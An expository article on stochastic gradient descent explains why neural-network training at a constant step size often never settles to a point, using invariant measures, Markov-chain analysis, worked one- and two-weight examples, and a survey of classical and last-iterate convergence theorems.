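# Invariant measures of stochastic gradient descent: describing neural-network training that never settles to a point

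## How stochastic gradient descent moves, and four meanings of "it has settled"

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks. A network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and the training loss measures how badly the network does on a fixed collection of examples. SGD repeatedly picks a few examples at random, computes a small change to the weights that would reduce the error on those examples, and applies it. After enough updates the loss usually levels off, and people say that training has converged.

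When the loss of a large network levels off, the weights often have not come to rest at the bottom of a valley. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet101, a 101-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The loss levelled off, but its slope at the current weights stayed about as steep as before. They proposed describing the end of training by an invariant measure, a probability distribution over weights that one more update leaves unchanged even though the weights themselves keep moving.

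Whether that description fits depends on what "settled" means. The word has at least four meanings in this literature, and a model with one weight and two data points is enough to show how they differ.

### Loss, gradients and step size

Suppose the training set has N examples, and write ℓᵢ(θ) for the error on example i when the weights are θ. The training loss L(θ) is the average of the ℓᵢ(θ) over all N examples. The full gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes of L, one slope per weight, and L falls fastest in the direction −∇L(θ). Computing it takes a pass over the whole training set. SGD saves that expense by using the mini-batch gradient g(θ), the same average over a small random batch. The update is

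θ ← θ − η g(θ),

where the step size η (practitioners usually say "learning rate") sets how far the weights move. Averaged over all the batches SGD might draw, g(θ) equals ∇L(θ). Any single batch gives a somewhat different answer, and the difference g(θ) − ∇L(θ) is the gradient noise.

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the full gradient is zero. SGD does not stop on reaching one, because the gradients on the separate batches cancel without each being zero, and the next batch will generally push the weights away again. The exception is interpolation, where the model can fit every training example at once. Every batch then has zero gradient at the minimum, so the noise vanishes there.

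Weight decay and normalization layers, both common, slightly change this description. Weight decay adds (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, with γ a small constant, so each update also shrinks the weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηγ. Normalization layers rescale the signals inside the network. Batch normalization, the version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, subtracts the batch average from each signal, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and then applies a trainable scale and shift. Doubling the weights that feed such a layer doubles both the signal and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

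Such weights are scale-invariant, meaning that the loss depends only on their direction. Because L(cθ) = L(θ) for every c > 0, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights and is 1/c times as large at cθ as at θ. A perpendicular step always lengthens the weights, and weight decay shortens them, so the two effects can balance at some length. The size of the gradient alone is a slightly misleading measure of progress, because lengthening the weights shrinks the gradient without changing the loss.

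### Why constant-step SGD is a Markov chain

For each example (or batch) i, define the map φᵢ(θ) = θ − η∇ℓᵢ(θ). One SGD update chooses i at random and applies φᵢ. If the step size is constant and every draw is independent of the earlier ones, the probabilities for the next weights depend only on the current weights, which makes SGD a Markov chain. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap*, used this to analyse SGD on strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with curvature (second derivative) that stays above some positive number. Treating a random process as a random choice among maps has a longer history in the study of fractals, where the collection of maps is called an iterated function system. Stenflo (2011) explains in *A survey of average contractive iterated function systems* that random maps can generate any Markov chain.

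The weights after k updates, the iterate θₖ, are random. Their probability distribution, the law of the iterate μₖ, is not. Shirokoff and Zaleski (2024), in *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write out how it evolves. The probability of landing in a region A at the next step is the average, over all examples i, of the probability of now being at a point that φᵢ sends into A:

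μₖ₊₁(A) = (1/N) · [μₖ(φ₁⁻¹(A)) + … + μₖ(φ_N⁻¹(A))].

This rule is deterministic and linear even when the loss is jagged and single runs are erratic, because the law describes the distribution of the parameters across all possible runs.

Most recipes for language models lower the step size during training, so the update rule changes with time and no single distribution can be invariant for the whole run. Constant steps remain common elsewhere. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the usual choice for large diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators. In the ImageNet recipe of Zhang and colleagues, the step size starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold every 30 epochs (passes over the data), so each stage is a constant-step chain that begins where the previous one ended. With momentum, each step also carries over part of the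 previous step, so the weights alone are no longer a Markov chain, but the weights together with the stored velocity are.

Most training code shuffles the examples and goes through all of them before reshuffling, so which examples can come next depends on which ones the epoch has already used. The weights alone therefore don't form a Markov chain from step to step. Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal (2026), in *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size*, recover one by looking only at the weights at the end of each epoch. They add a little Gaussian noise to smooth out the discreteness of the shuffles, and prove that the resulting chain has a unique invariant distribution if the average update pulls towards a solution from everywhere.

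### Four senses of settling

1. *The weights converge to a point.* Along the run, θₖ approaches some fixed θ*. With a constant step size this is a demanding condition. The steps η g(θₖ) must shrink to nothing while every batch keeps coming up, so every mini-batch gradient, and not merely their average, has to vanish at θ*.

2. *The law of the iterate converges.* Imagine a huge number of independent runs, stop them all at update k, and make a histogram of their weights. The histogram approaches a fixed shape as k grows.

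3. *Time averages converge.* Take one run and any continuous function h of the weights, such as the loss. The average of h(θ₁), …, h(θₙ) approaches a limit as n grows. In terms of distributions, this concerns the empirical measure, which puts weight 1/n on each of the first n iterates of that single run.

4. *The average one-step change in the loss tends to zero.* Here the quantity is the mean of L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) over the first n updates. A loss that stays bounded is enough to guarantee it.

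The last of these is a weak condition. Shirokoff and Zaleski mention a case with two training examples, whose losses are ℓ₁(θ) = θ and ℓ₂(θ) = −θ. The training loss and the full gradient are zero everywhere, but each update moves θ by η to the left or right with equal probability. The loss therefore stays constant while θ follows a random walk that spreads out for ever.

An invariant measure is a distribution μ that the rule for μₖ₊₁ above leaves unchanged. If the weights have distribution μ before an update, they also have it afterward, so the average loss stays the same, as does the average of any other bounded function of the weights. The simplest kind of invariant measure puts all its probability on a point θ* where every mini-batch gradient is zero. Most invariant measures are spread out, and under them the weights move at every step while their distribution stays the same.

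An invariant measure need not be unique, which is why ergodicity matters. An invariant measure is ergodic when time averages along a typical run started from it equal averages over it. For example, the double-well loss L(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 has minima at −1 and 1. Suppose we run noiseless gradient descent on it with a small step, starting from +½ or −½ with equal probability. Each run converges to the minimum on its side of 0, so the distribution of the iterate converges to one with half its probability at each minimum. This limiting distribution is invariant but not ergodic, because its average of θ is 0, while the time average of θ along any run started from it is 1 or −1. The point mass at either minimum is both invariant and ergodic.

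With noise the picture is similar, but the wells widen into regions. For losses that split into a sum of one-variable functions, with no critical point shared by all the examples, Shirokoff and Zaleski prove that (for small enough η) the weights enter one of finitely many disjoint boxes and never leave it. Each box carries exactly one invariant measure, and the law of the iterate converges geometrically fast to a mixture of these measures. Neural network losses don't separate this way, but in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022), Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues argue that we should still expect many ergodic measures, so the limit of a time average can depend on where the run began. They trained four copies of the image classifier VGG16 on the small-image dataset CIFAR10. The weights moved through different regions, while the running averages of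 test accuracy converged toward one another. They therefore assume that time averages of the loss have the same limit across runs, but don't assume this for the weights.

### Two data points, worked in full

Let the model have a single weight θ and let the data be x = 0 and x = 1, drawn with equal chance, with loss ½(θ − x)². The training loss is

L(θ) = ¼θ² + ¼(θ − 1)² = ½(θ − ½)² + ⅛.

Its minimum is ⅛, at θ = ½, and no setting does better because no single number equals both 0 and 1. The full gradient is θ − ½. The gradient on one example is θ − x, so the update reads

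θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηx.

Each update moves the weight a fraction η of the way towards the example it has just drawn.

With η = ½, an update changes θ to θ/2 if the data point is 0 and to θ/2 + ½ if it is 1. Halving a number shifts its binary digits one place to the right, and adding ½ puts a 1 in the vacant first place, so each update makes the newest data point the first digit. Starting from θ = 0 and drawing 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the weight goes ½, ¼, ⅛, 9/16, 25/32. In binary, 25/32 is 0.11001, which is the draws in reverse order. After many updates the digits are a long string of fair coin tosses, so θ is approximately uniformly distributed on [0, 1].

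Invariance is also easy to check directly. If θ is uniform on [0, 1], then θ/2 is uniform on [0, ½] and θ/2 + ½ is uniform on [½, 1], so an equal mixture of the two is uniform on [0, 1].

With η = 2/3 the update is θ/3 or θ/3 + 2/3, and the same argument works in base three. Each update makes the first digit 0 or 2, never 1. The numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written with only 0s and 2s in base three form the Cantor set, which is what remains after deleting the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The invariant measure is the Cantor distribution, which spreads probability evenly over that set. No single point has positive probability, but the set has total length zero, since the length remaining after k rounds of deletion is (2/3)ᵏ. *Iterated Function Systems with a Given Continuous Stationary Distribution* (Stenflo, 2012) gives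 both the uniform and the Cantor distribution as invariant measures of random maps. Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues present the Cantor case explicitly as SGD in *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2021). Their second loss differs from the one above only by a constant, so the gradients are the same. They found similar fractal patterns when they ran SGD with large steps on a regression with five data points and two weights.

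In the Cantor case, the minimum, θ = ½, lies in the middle of the largest gap. A run that starts there moves to 1/6 or 5/6 on the first step. After that the weight is never closer than 1/6 to the minimum, so the full gradient is at least 1/6 in size at every later step. At η = ½, a typical run occasionally comes arbitrarily close to the minimum, and each time the next update moves it to about ¼ or ¾.

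The mean and variance need no fractals. Let m and V be the mean and variance of θ under the invariant measure. Taking averages on both sides of the update gives m = (1 − η)m + η/2, so m = ½, the minimum itself. (Dieuleveut and colleagues show that this holds for quadratic losses in general, and that for other strongly convex losses the mean is typically off by an amount proportional to η.) For the variance, the new data point is independent of the current weight and has variance ¼, so

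V = (1 − η)²V + η²/4.

Since 1 − (1 − η)² = η(2 − η), this solves to

V = η / (4(2 − η)).

At η = ½ the formula gives a variance of 1/12, the same as that of a uniform variable on [0, 1]. Hu and colleagues obtain a variance of ησ²/(d(2 − ηd)) for a quadratic of curvature d with Gaussian gradient noise of variance σ², and the two formulas agree when d = 1 and σ² = ¼. Their invariant measure is Gaussian. The shape of the noise distribution affects the shape of the invariant measure but not its variance.

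From V the other averages follow. The mean loss is ⅛ + V/2 and the mean squared full gradient is V.

| Step size η | Where the weight ends up | Mean squared full gradient, V | Mean loss (minimum 0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | all of [0, 1], mostly close to ½ | 0.0013 | 0.1256 |
| 1/3 | all of [0, 1] | 1/20 | 0.150 |
| 1/2 | uniform on [0, 1] | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | Cantor set | 1/8 | 0.1875 |
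| 1 | exactly 0 or 1, the latest data point | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 3/2 | uniform on [−1, 2] | 3/4 | 0.5 |

At η = ½, then, the mean loss is 1/6 against an attainable ⅛, and the mean squared full gradient is 1/12, a typical gradient of about 0.29. Individual losses keep ranging between ⅛ and ¼. In the long run their average does not change, and one can see how that comes about by computing the expected change in loss from a given weight:

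1/32 − (3/8)(θ − ½)².

On average, the next update lowers the loss when θ is far from the minimum and raises it when θ is close, because near the minimum the noise adds more to the loss than the gradient removes. The average of (θ − ½)² over the uniform distribution is 1/12, and at that value the two effects cancel exactly. Smaller steps reduce all the excess quantities roughly in proportion to η, but none of them reaches zero for any positive η.

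All of this assumes that the chain converges to its invariant measure, which it does quickly here. If two runs start at different points but use the same sequence of data points, the gap between them is multiplied by |1 − η| at every update, whichever points are drawn. At η = ½, ten updates reduce the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that for strongly convex losses, runs given the same data approach one another exponentially fast on average, which implies that the law converges to a unique invariant measure. Camuto and colleagues use a looser condition, which lets some of the maps stretch distances as long as the average logarithm of the stretching factors is negative. For example, maps that multiply distances by 1.5 half of the time and by 0.5 the other half satisfy this condition, since 1.5 × 0.5 is below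 1.

Neither condition carries over directly to neural networks. Shirokoff and Zaleski point out that when an example's loss is not convex, its map does not contract at any small step size.

The binary picture also explains how the distribution of the weight can converge although no run does. Stenflo's survey compares the ordinary iterates with reversed ones, which apply the same random maps in the opposite order. In the two-point example, the ordinary iterate puts each new digit at the front, so the weight keeps jumping, while the reversed iterate puts each new digit at the end and so converges. At any fixed k the two have the same distribution, because reversing a string of independent coin tosses does not change its distribution. The convergence of the reversed iterates therefore proves that the distribution of the ordinary iterates converges, but it is not evidence that training settles.

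The law of the weight converges only in the weak sense, meaning that averages of continuous functions converge but the probabilities of some sets do not. Starting from θ₀ = 0 with η = ½, the weight after k updates is equally likely to be any of the 2ᵏ values 0, 1/2ᵏ, 2/2ᵏ, …, (2ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ. As k grows, these values fill [0, 1] more finely, and the average of any continuous function tends to its average under the uniform distribution. But the weight is always a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so the set of all such fractions has probability one after every update, while its probability under the uniform distribution is zero.

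For other step sizes, the shape of the invariant measure is a nontrivial problem, studied under the name Bernoulli convolutions. When η is between ½ and 1, the measure is supported on a Cantor-like set with gaps. When η is below ½, the gaps close, and *almost* every sufficiently small step size gives an ordinary density, according to the survey *Recent progress on Bernoulli convolutions* (2016). Some step sizes below ½ give no density. One is η ≈ 0.382, for which 1 − η is the inverse of the golden ratio, even though the weight can reach every part of [0, 1]. Proving that a specific step size gives a density has been hard. *On L^p density of self-similar measures and Bernoulli convolutions* (2026) proves that the density exists and is continuous for every step size 1/n with n at least 588, which does not cover η = 1/3.

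None of this affects the average loss, which depends only on the weight's mean and variance. It does matter when researchers replace SGD with a diffusion, a continuous random motion, as they commonly do. Shirokoff and Zaleski warn that this approximation can get both the smoothness and the number of the invariant measures wrong.

Shuffling also changes the invariant measure. Suppose each epoch visits both data points once in random order, still with η = ½. If the weight starts an epoch at θ, it ends at θ/4 + ½ or θ/4 + ¼, depending on the order. The invariant measure at epoch ends is a Cantor-like distribution between 1/3 and 2/3, with variance 1/60, a fifth of the value for independent draws. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that reshuffling generally leaves the weights in a tighter neighbourhood of the solution. If you measure a trained network only at the ends of epochs, you sample this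 tighter distribution. In the middle of an epoch, the variance in this example is 1/15, four times as large.

### A noiseless case in which the law never settles

In the two-point example, the histogram over many runs and the histogram over one long run converge to the same distribution. Stenflo notes that this happens with probability one whenever the maps contract on average. The two histograms are still distinct objects, and they no longer match when the noise is removed.

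Let L(θ) = θ²/2, with no data and no randomness, and let the learning rate be η = 2. The gradient is θ, so the update is θ ← θ − 2θ = −θ. The weight flips sign at every step, so it does not converge unless its starting value θ₀ is 0. The loss stays constant at θ₀²/2, and the gradient has constant size |θ₀|.

The time average of any function h along the run converges to the mean of h(θ₀) and h(−θ₀), and the empirical measure converges to the distribution that puts probability ½ on each of the two points. But the law of the iterate has no limit. Every run from θ₀ is at θ₀ after an even number of updates and at −θ₀ after an odd number, so the law alternates between two point masses.

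There is also no single invariant measure that every run approaches. Each pair {θ₀, −θ₀} carries its own ergodic invariant measure. Any distribution symmetric about zero is also invariant, because it is a mixture of these measures. If the starting weight is drawn from such a mixture, its distribution stays the same at every update, although each run still averages only over its own pair. A larger |θ₀| gives a permanently larger loss, so we cannot tell whether the loss is low from knowing that it is steady, or even that the weights are distributed according to an invariant measure.

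The step size 2 is exactly 2 divided by the curvature here. With a slightly smaller step the weights converge to zero, and with a slightly larger one they diverge. On losses that are not quadratic, cycles can persist without such a precisely chosen step size. Zhang and colleagues ran plain gradient descent on 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, whose curvature never exceeds 100. With η = 0.01 the weights quickly reached a stationary point. With η = 0.04, twice the limit of 2/100 below which convergence is guaranteed, the last 500 of 2,000 iterates kept jumping among a few points. The running averages of the loss and the gradient norm both levelled off, with the gradient norm's average well above zero.

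## The view that training converges to a single point

In the examples so far, a constant step size keeps the weights moving. In the classical theory of SGD, the step size shrinks during the run, and the weights approach a single point where the full gradient is zero. This result holds under conditions that theorists have been loosening since the 1950s.

### Letting the step size shrink

The theory grew out of a problem in statistics. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the level x at which the average response to an experiment equals a target, when each trial gives only one noisy response. In bioassay, for example, the experimenter sets a dose and learns only whether the subject responded. The Robbins-Monro rule raises x after a response below the target and lowers it after a response above, multiplying each correction by a factor that shrinks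 from trial to trial. If the response is a mini-batch gradient and the target is zero, this rule is SGD.

They proved that x converges in probability to the right level if the responses stay within fixed limits and the average response rises with x. For SGD, that means a bowl-shaped loss in one weight. The step sizes must satisfy two conditions, which in their usual modern form are

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … = ∞  and  η₁² + η₂² + η₃² + … < ∞.

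The choice ηₖ = 1/k meets both conditions. In the two-point example, where the data are 0 and 1, the update becomes θ ← (1 − 1/k)θ + x/k, so the weight after k updates is the average of the first k data points. This average converges to the minimum, ½, by the law of large numbers, and its variance is 1/(4k).

The infinite sum lets the weight travel any distance. With steps 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite, the weight on average never closes more than half of its starting distance from ½. The finite sum of squares limits the noise, because update k adds variance proportional to ηₖ².

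Neural network losses are not bowl-shaped, so the convergence guarantees for them are weaker. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, assumes that the curvature never exceeds some β, that the loss never falls below some L*, and that the variance of the gradient noise grows no faster than the loss. If the step sizes also meet the two conditions, the loss converges with probability one, though its limit may differ from run to run. The full gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, but this theorem does not rule out large gradients in between.

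Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent schemes for Lojasiewicz-landscapes*, prove that the weights converge if they stay within a bounded region and the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with softplus, sigmoid or hyperbolic-tangent activations have analytic losses when the data are bounded. Some condition like this is necessary, because even noiseless descent on an infinitely differentiable loss can keep moving forever inside a bounded region without converging. The theorem does not cover the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero.

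The limit may also be a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under its assumptions, SGD avoids strict saddles with probability one. SGD may still converge to a poor local minimum, and *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) points out that a small gradient cannot be used to tell poor minima from good ones.

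The condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum excludes the schedule 1/√k, which many rate theorems use. Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, allow this schedule by requiring only that the p-th powers of the step sizes have a finite sum for some p > 2. They still prove that the loss and the gradient converge, but they assume that the loss grows without limit as the weights do. A loss with scale-invariant weights violates this assumption unless weight decay is added.

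### What a constant step size leaves behind

The standard bound for constant steps takes only a few lines to derive. If the curvature of L is at most β, then moving the weights by a vector v changes the loss by at most ∇L(θ)·v + (β/2)‖v‖². An SGD update has v = −ηg(θ). Now average over the random batch. The mean of g is ∇L, and the mean of ‖g‖² is ‖∇L‖² plus the noise variance, which we assume is at most σ². The expected loss after the update is therefore at most

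L(θ) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L(θ)‖² + βη²σ²/2.

The middle term is the progress from following the slope, and the last term is the loss that noise adds when the surface curves upward. If η ≤ 1/β, the bracket is at least ½, and rearranging gives, on average,

(η/2)‖∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ L(θₜ) − L(θₜ₊₁) + βη²σ²/2.

Add this up over T updates. The intermediate losses cancel, and what remains of them is at most L₀ − L*, where L₀ is the starting loss. Dividing by ηT/2 gives

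average of ‖∇L‖² over the run ≤ 2(L₀ − L*)/(ηT) + βησ².

Weissmann derives the corresponding bound for changing step sizes in the same way. In the bound for a constant step size, the first term shrinks as the run gets longer. The second term, known as the noise floor, does not depend on T. Once the squared gradient is of the order of βησ², noise raises the loss by about as much per update as the gradient lowers it.

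In the two-point example, β = 1 and σ² = ¼, so at η = ½ the floor is 1/8. Starting from θ = 0, the first term is 1/(2T), which after 400 updates is a hundredth of the floor. The true mean squared gradient under the invariant measure is 1/12. The floor is higher only because we rounded the bracket down to ½. If we keep 1 − βη/2 instead, the floor becomes βησ²/(2 − βη), which is exactly 1/12 here, because the curvature inequality is an equality for a quadratic loss. This sharper bound holds for every η below 2/β. At η = 2/β the progress term vanishes, and noiseless descent on θ²/2 flips between two points for ever.

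So the classical theory allows the gradient to level off above zero at a constant step size. Taking smaller steps for longer lowers the theory's bound on the gradient. For a run of known length T, the best constant step size is proportional to 1/√T, and the bound becomes 2√(2βσ²(L₀ − L*)/T). Halving the size of the gradient in this bound takes sixteen times as many updates.

The bound concerns the average over the run, so the gradient can still be large near the end. In *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations*, Li and Tan (2026) show that bounded noise can prevent Muon, an optimizer popular for language models, from converging if the step size and momentum stay fixed. With shrinking steps and rising momentum, the gradient goes to zero, but they construct a smooth loss on which no power of 1/t bounds the gradient at every late update t. Such a rate holds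 only after excluding a set of updates whose share of the run tends to zero.

### When the model can fit every example

SGD with a constant step size can converge to a point if the gradient noise vanishes there. Suppose a model predicts y = θx with loss ½(θx − y)², and the data are the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), which θ = 1 fits exactly. The gradients on the two examples are θ − 1 and 4(θ − 1), so the difference between them shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1. With step size η = 0.2, each update multiplies the distance from 1 by 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the example. After ten draws of each, the distance is about a hundred-millionth of its starting value. The invariant measure is a point mass at 1.

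The noise floor was derived by assuming the same σ² everywhere, so it doesn't account for this. For non-convex losses, *Almost sure convergence rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent and Stochastic Heavy Ball* (2020) gives convergence rates for the squared gradient norm after k steps. The rate is close to 1/√k in general and improves to 1/k when the model has enough parameters to fit all the training data.

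Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, tested the distinction on a narrow convolutional network with 8 channels and a wide one with 64. They trained both on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million updates, holding the length of the weights fixed so that normalization could not change the effective step size. The narrow network cannot fit all the images, and its loss levelled off at a value that increased with the step size. The wide network can fit them, and at small step sizes its loss was still falling when training stopped. At moderate step sizes its loss levelled off too, so the capacity to fit the data was not enough by itself to keep the loss falling.

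They attribute the difference to the ratio between the full gradient and its noise near the optimum. They also note that many large foundation models resemble the narrow network, because their training sets are too big to memorize. Such models mostly cannot converge to a point this way, so the step size has to shrink for them to converge.

### Guarantees for the last iterate

Ou, Paudice and Wang (2026) observe in *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* that people monitor and deploy the last iterate and use it to decide when to stop, while the classical guarantees concern averaged iterates. Recent theorems therefore bound the last iterate's expected excess loss (its expected loss minus the minimum loss). They assume convex losses.

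In general the excess shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems*, proved this without assuming uniformly bounded noise. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) gives ln T/√T for a step-size schedule that works at any stopping time, and 1/√T if the run length is fixed in advance. Knowing the length helps because one can then save the smallest steps for the end. *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal* (2026) traces the history of schedules that depend on the run length.

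Interpolation allows a faster rate. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) gave the best rate known that year for a constant step η = 1/β, which was 1/√T. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) improved this to 1/T for every constant η below 2/β, which is the best possible up to a factor of log³T.

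The proof compares a run with a copy that skips a block of h consecutive updates. The draws are independent, so the shortened run has the same distribution as the original run h updates earlier. When η ≤ 2/β, gradient steps on a convex loss never push apart two runs that use the same example, so the shortened run stays near the full one. The typical gradient at a late update therefore cannot differ much from the typical gradient h updates earlier. Comparing at lags of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on links the last iterate to the average of the run in about log T comparisons.

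If the mini-batch gradients do not vanish at the minimum, the bound also includes a term proportional to η times the noise variance there, which persists as long as the step size η is constant. So even the sharpest theorem guarantees convergence to a point only under interpolation, where those gradients do vanish, or with a shrinking step size.

These results concern expectations, and a single run can do worse. Ou and colleagues study how fast the excess loss falls along almost every individual run. For smooth convex losses with a stationary minimum, the best guaranteed rate for the last iterate is k^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, and for non-smooth ones it is k^(−1/4). A suitable average of the iterates comes close to k^(−1/2). After a million updates, these powers are about 0.01, 0.03 and 0.001, respectively. No deterministic schedule with a fixed cap on its step sizes improves the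 worst case, because the steps must be big enough to cross flat regions and small enough to withstand an extreme draw, which is unlikely at any given update but certain to recur over an endless run.

One theorem about convex losses describes the loss curves of language models surprisingly well. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared a last-iterate bound with the training of a language model with 210 million parameters. They tested two common schedules that end with a step size at or near zero. One lowers the step size along a cosine curve, and the other holds it constant until a final linear cooldown. The bound reproduced the shapes of the loss curves, including the sudden drop when the cooldown begins. A standard bound on the best iterate so far did not. The bound matched only the shapes,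 and the model was trained with AdamW, an adaptive optimizer, while the theorem is about SGD.

The same drop occurs in the two-point example. If training runs at η = ½ until the variance is 1/12 and then uses the step sizes 1/4, 1/5, …, 1/100, these 97 updates reduce the variance to 1/400 and the mean loss from 0.167 to 0.126. The minimum loss is 0.125.

Training can converge without the gradient vanishing. In the calculations of Schaipp and colleagues, the sudden drop is clear only if they assume that the gradients do *not* shrink to zero. The theorem allows this because it covers losses with kinks. On L(θ) = |θ|, for example, shrinking steps bring the weight to 0 while the slope stays at 1 or −1 all the way.

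Decay can also help a run find a better point. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) studies SGD with Gaussian noise on losses that, after a rotation, split into a sum of functions of a few variables each. Some of these losses have local minima that trap SGD for a time exponential in the number of weights, at any fixed step small enough for the required accuracy. A decaying schedule gets near the global minimum in polynomial time. Network losses don't split this way, so the result is only suggestive for them.

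The weights stop moving when the step size reaches zero, wherever they are. Dereich and Kassing note that if the step size shrinks as a power of the step number k, and faster than 1/k, the weights converge, but not necessarily to a stationary point. A finite schedule that ends at zero can also stop the weights at a non-stationary point, so a trained model's weights coming to rest is no evidence that its gradient vanished.

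### Which assumptions fail in deep networks

The convergence argument relies mainly on bounded curvature, which the descent bound uses in its first line. The bound needs the curvature to be at most β only along the segments between each iterate and its possible successors, which is weaker than a bound everywhere. Even so, ReLU networks have kinks, and for scale-invariant weights the curvature grows like 1/‖θ‖² as the weights shrink, so no single β works for all weight norms. Zhang and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the curvature can adapt to the step size, in which case β cannot be fixed in advance.

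Zhang and colleagues say that neural networks are commonly trained with step sizes that violate the condition η < 2/β. At those step sizes, the descent bound does not guarantee progress. They also found larger gradients at smaller step sizes on ImageNet, the opposite of what we would expect from the noise floor βησ² if β and σ² stayed fixed.

Their objection to assuming bounded noise is weaker. The noise in their ImageNet run did increase during training, but Weissmann's assumption lets the variance grow with the loss, and Garrigos and colleagues need no uniform bound. Those theorems still require smoothness, and the last-iterate rates also require convexity.

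Zhang and colleagues did see the gradient go to zero in one of their experiments, on CIFAR-10, which is small enough for a network to fit completely.

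## The view that only the time average settles: invariant measures

For runs in which the gradient does not go to zero, Zhang and colleagues proposed a weaker notion of convergence. It requires only that the empirical measure of the run become approximately invariant, regardless of where the weights end up. This means that if we pick one of the first n iterates at random and apply one more SGD update, the average losses before and after the update should agree more and more closely as n grows.

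The idea came partly from their ImageNet run, where the loss averaged over each epoch gave a much smoother curve than the loss at each epoch's last iterate. This suggested that the time average, rather than the iterates, had converged.

### Two weights and no noise

A change of variables explains why their illustration, plain gradient descent on 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, settles at η = 0.01 but keeps jumping at η = 0.04. Let u = θ₁ + θ₂ and w = θ₁ − θ₂ − π. The loss becomes −50(cos u + cos w), and the update splits into two copies of the same rule:

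u ← u − 100η sin u,  w ← w − 100η sin w.

The loss reaches its minimum, −100, at u = w = 0. With η = 0.01, one update turns a small deviation x from zero into x − sin x, or about x³/6, so a deviation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.00017. With η = 0.04, each update multiplies a small deviation by −3 near even multiples of π and by 5 near odd ones. Since u and w are multiples of π at every stationary point, all the stationary points, including the minima, repel the iterates.

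An intermediate step size, η = 0.025, gives a simple cycle. From almost every start, u and w both eventually alternate between about 1.131 and −1.131. The cosine is the same at both values, so the loss stays at about −42.6. The gradient norm also stays constant, at about 90. The loss curve would look converged, although the loss is far above its minimum and the weights move a long way at every update. The empirical measure converges to an invariant distribution with half its probability on each of two points.

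### Why the average change has to vanish

The proof takes a few lines. Let φ be any function of the weights whose values stay in an interval of width R. The loss is the main example. Write Pφ(θ) for the expected value of φ after one SGD update from θ. We want to show that the average of φ(θₜ) − Pφ(θₜ) over the first n iterates is small. Adding and subtracting φ(θₜ₊₁) splits it into two averages:

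(1/n) Σ [φ(θₜ) − φ(θₜ₊₁)] + (1/n) Σ [φ(θₜ₊₁) − Pφ(θₜ)].

In the first sum, each term cancels part of the next. Only [φ(θ₁) − φ(θₙ₊₁)]/n survives, and its size is at most R/n.

The second sum contains the noise. Each term is the value of φ after an update minus its expected value given the past. These terms have mean zero given the past, so the sum is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a sum is likely to be from zero when its terms are bounded. Here it shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of the terms is at most R√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) in absolute value.

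The average expected change in loss therefore goes to zero like 1/√n, or like 1/n without noise. In the two-point example with η = ½, the loss stays between ⅛ and ¼, so R = ⅛. After 10,000 updates, the average expected change is within about 0.002 of zero with 99% probability.

The argument uses only the boundedness of φ. If a sign error made SGD climb the loss, and clipping kept the weights in a box, the loss would still be bounded and its average change would vanish at the same rate.

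### The network theorems and their constants

To apply the argument to neural networks, one has to show that the loss stays bounded. Zhang and colleagues prove this in two theorems, neither of which assumes bounded curvature.

Theorem 4.3 covers fully connected networks with L layers, trained with weight decay γ on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. The inputs have length at most 1, and the activation functions pass through zero with slope at most c. The step size is at most 1/γ. The theorem also restricts the starting weights. Each layer's matrix must have a norm (the largest factor by which it stretches a vector) of at most w, where

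w = (γ / (√2 cᴸ))^(1/(L−2)).

If every layer starts within this limit, the gradient can lengthen a layer by no more than weight decay shortens it, so every iterate stays within the limit and the loss stays bounded.

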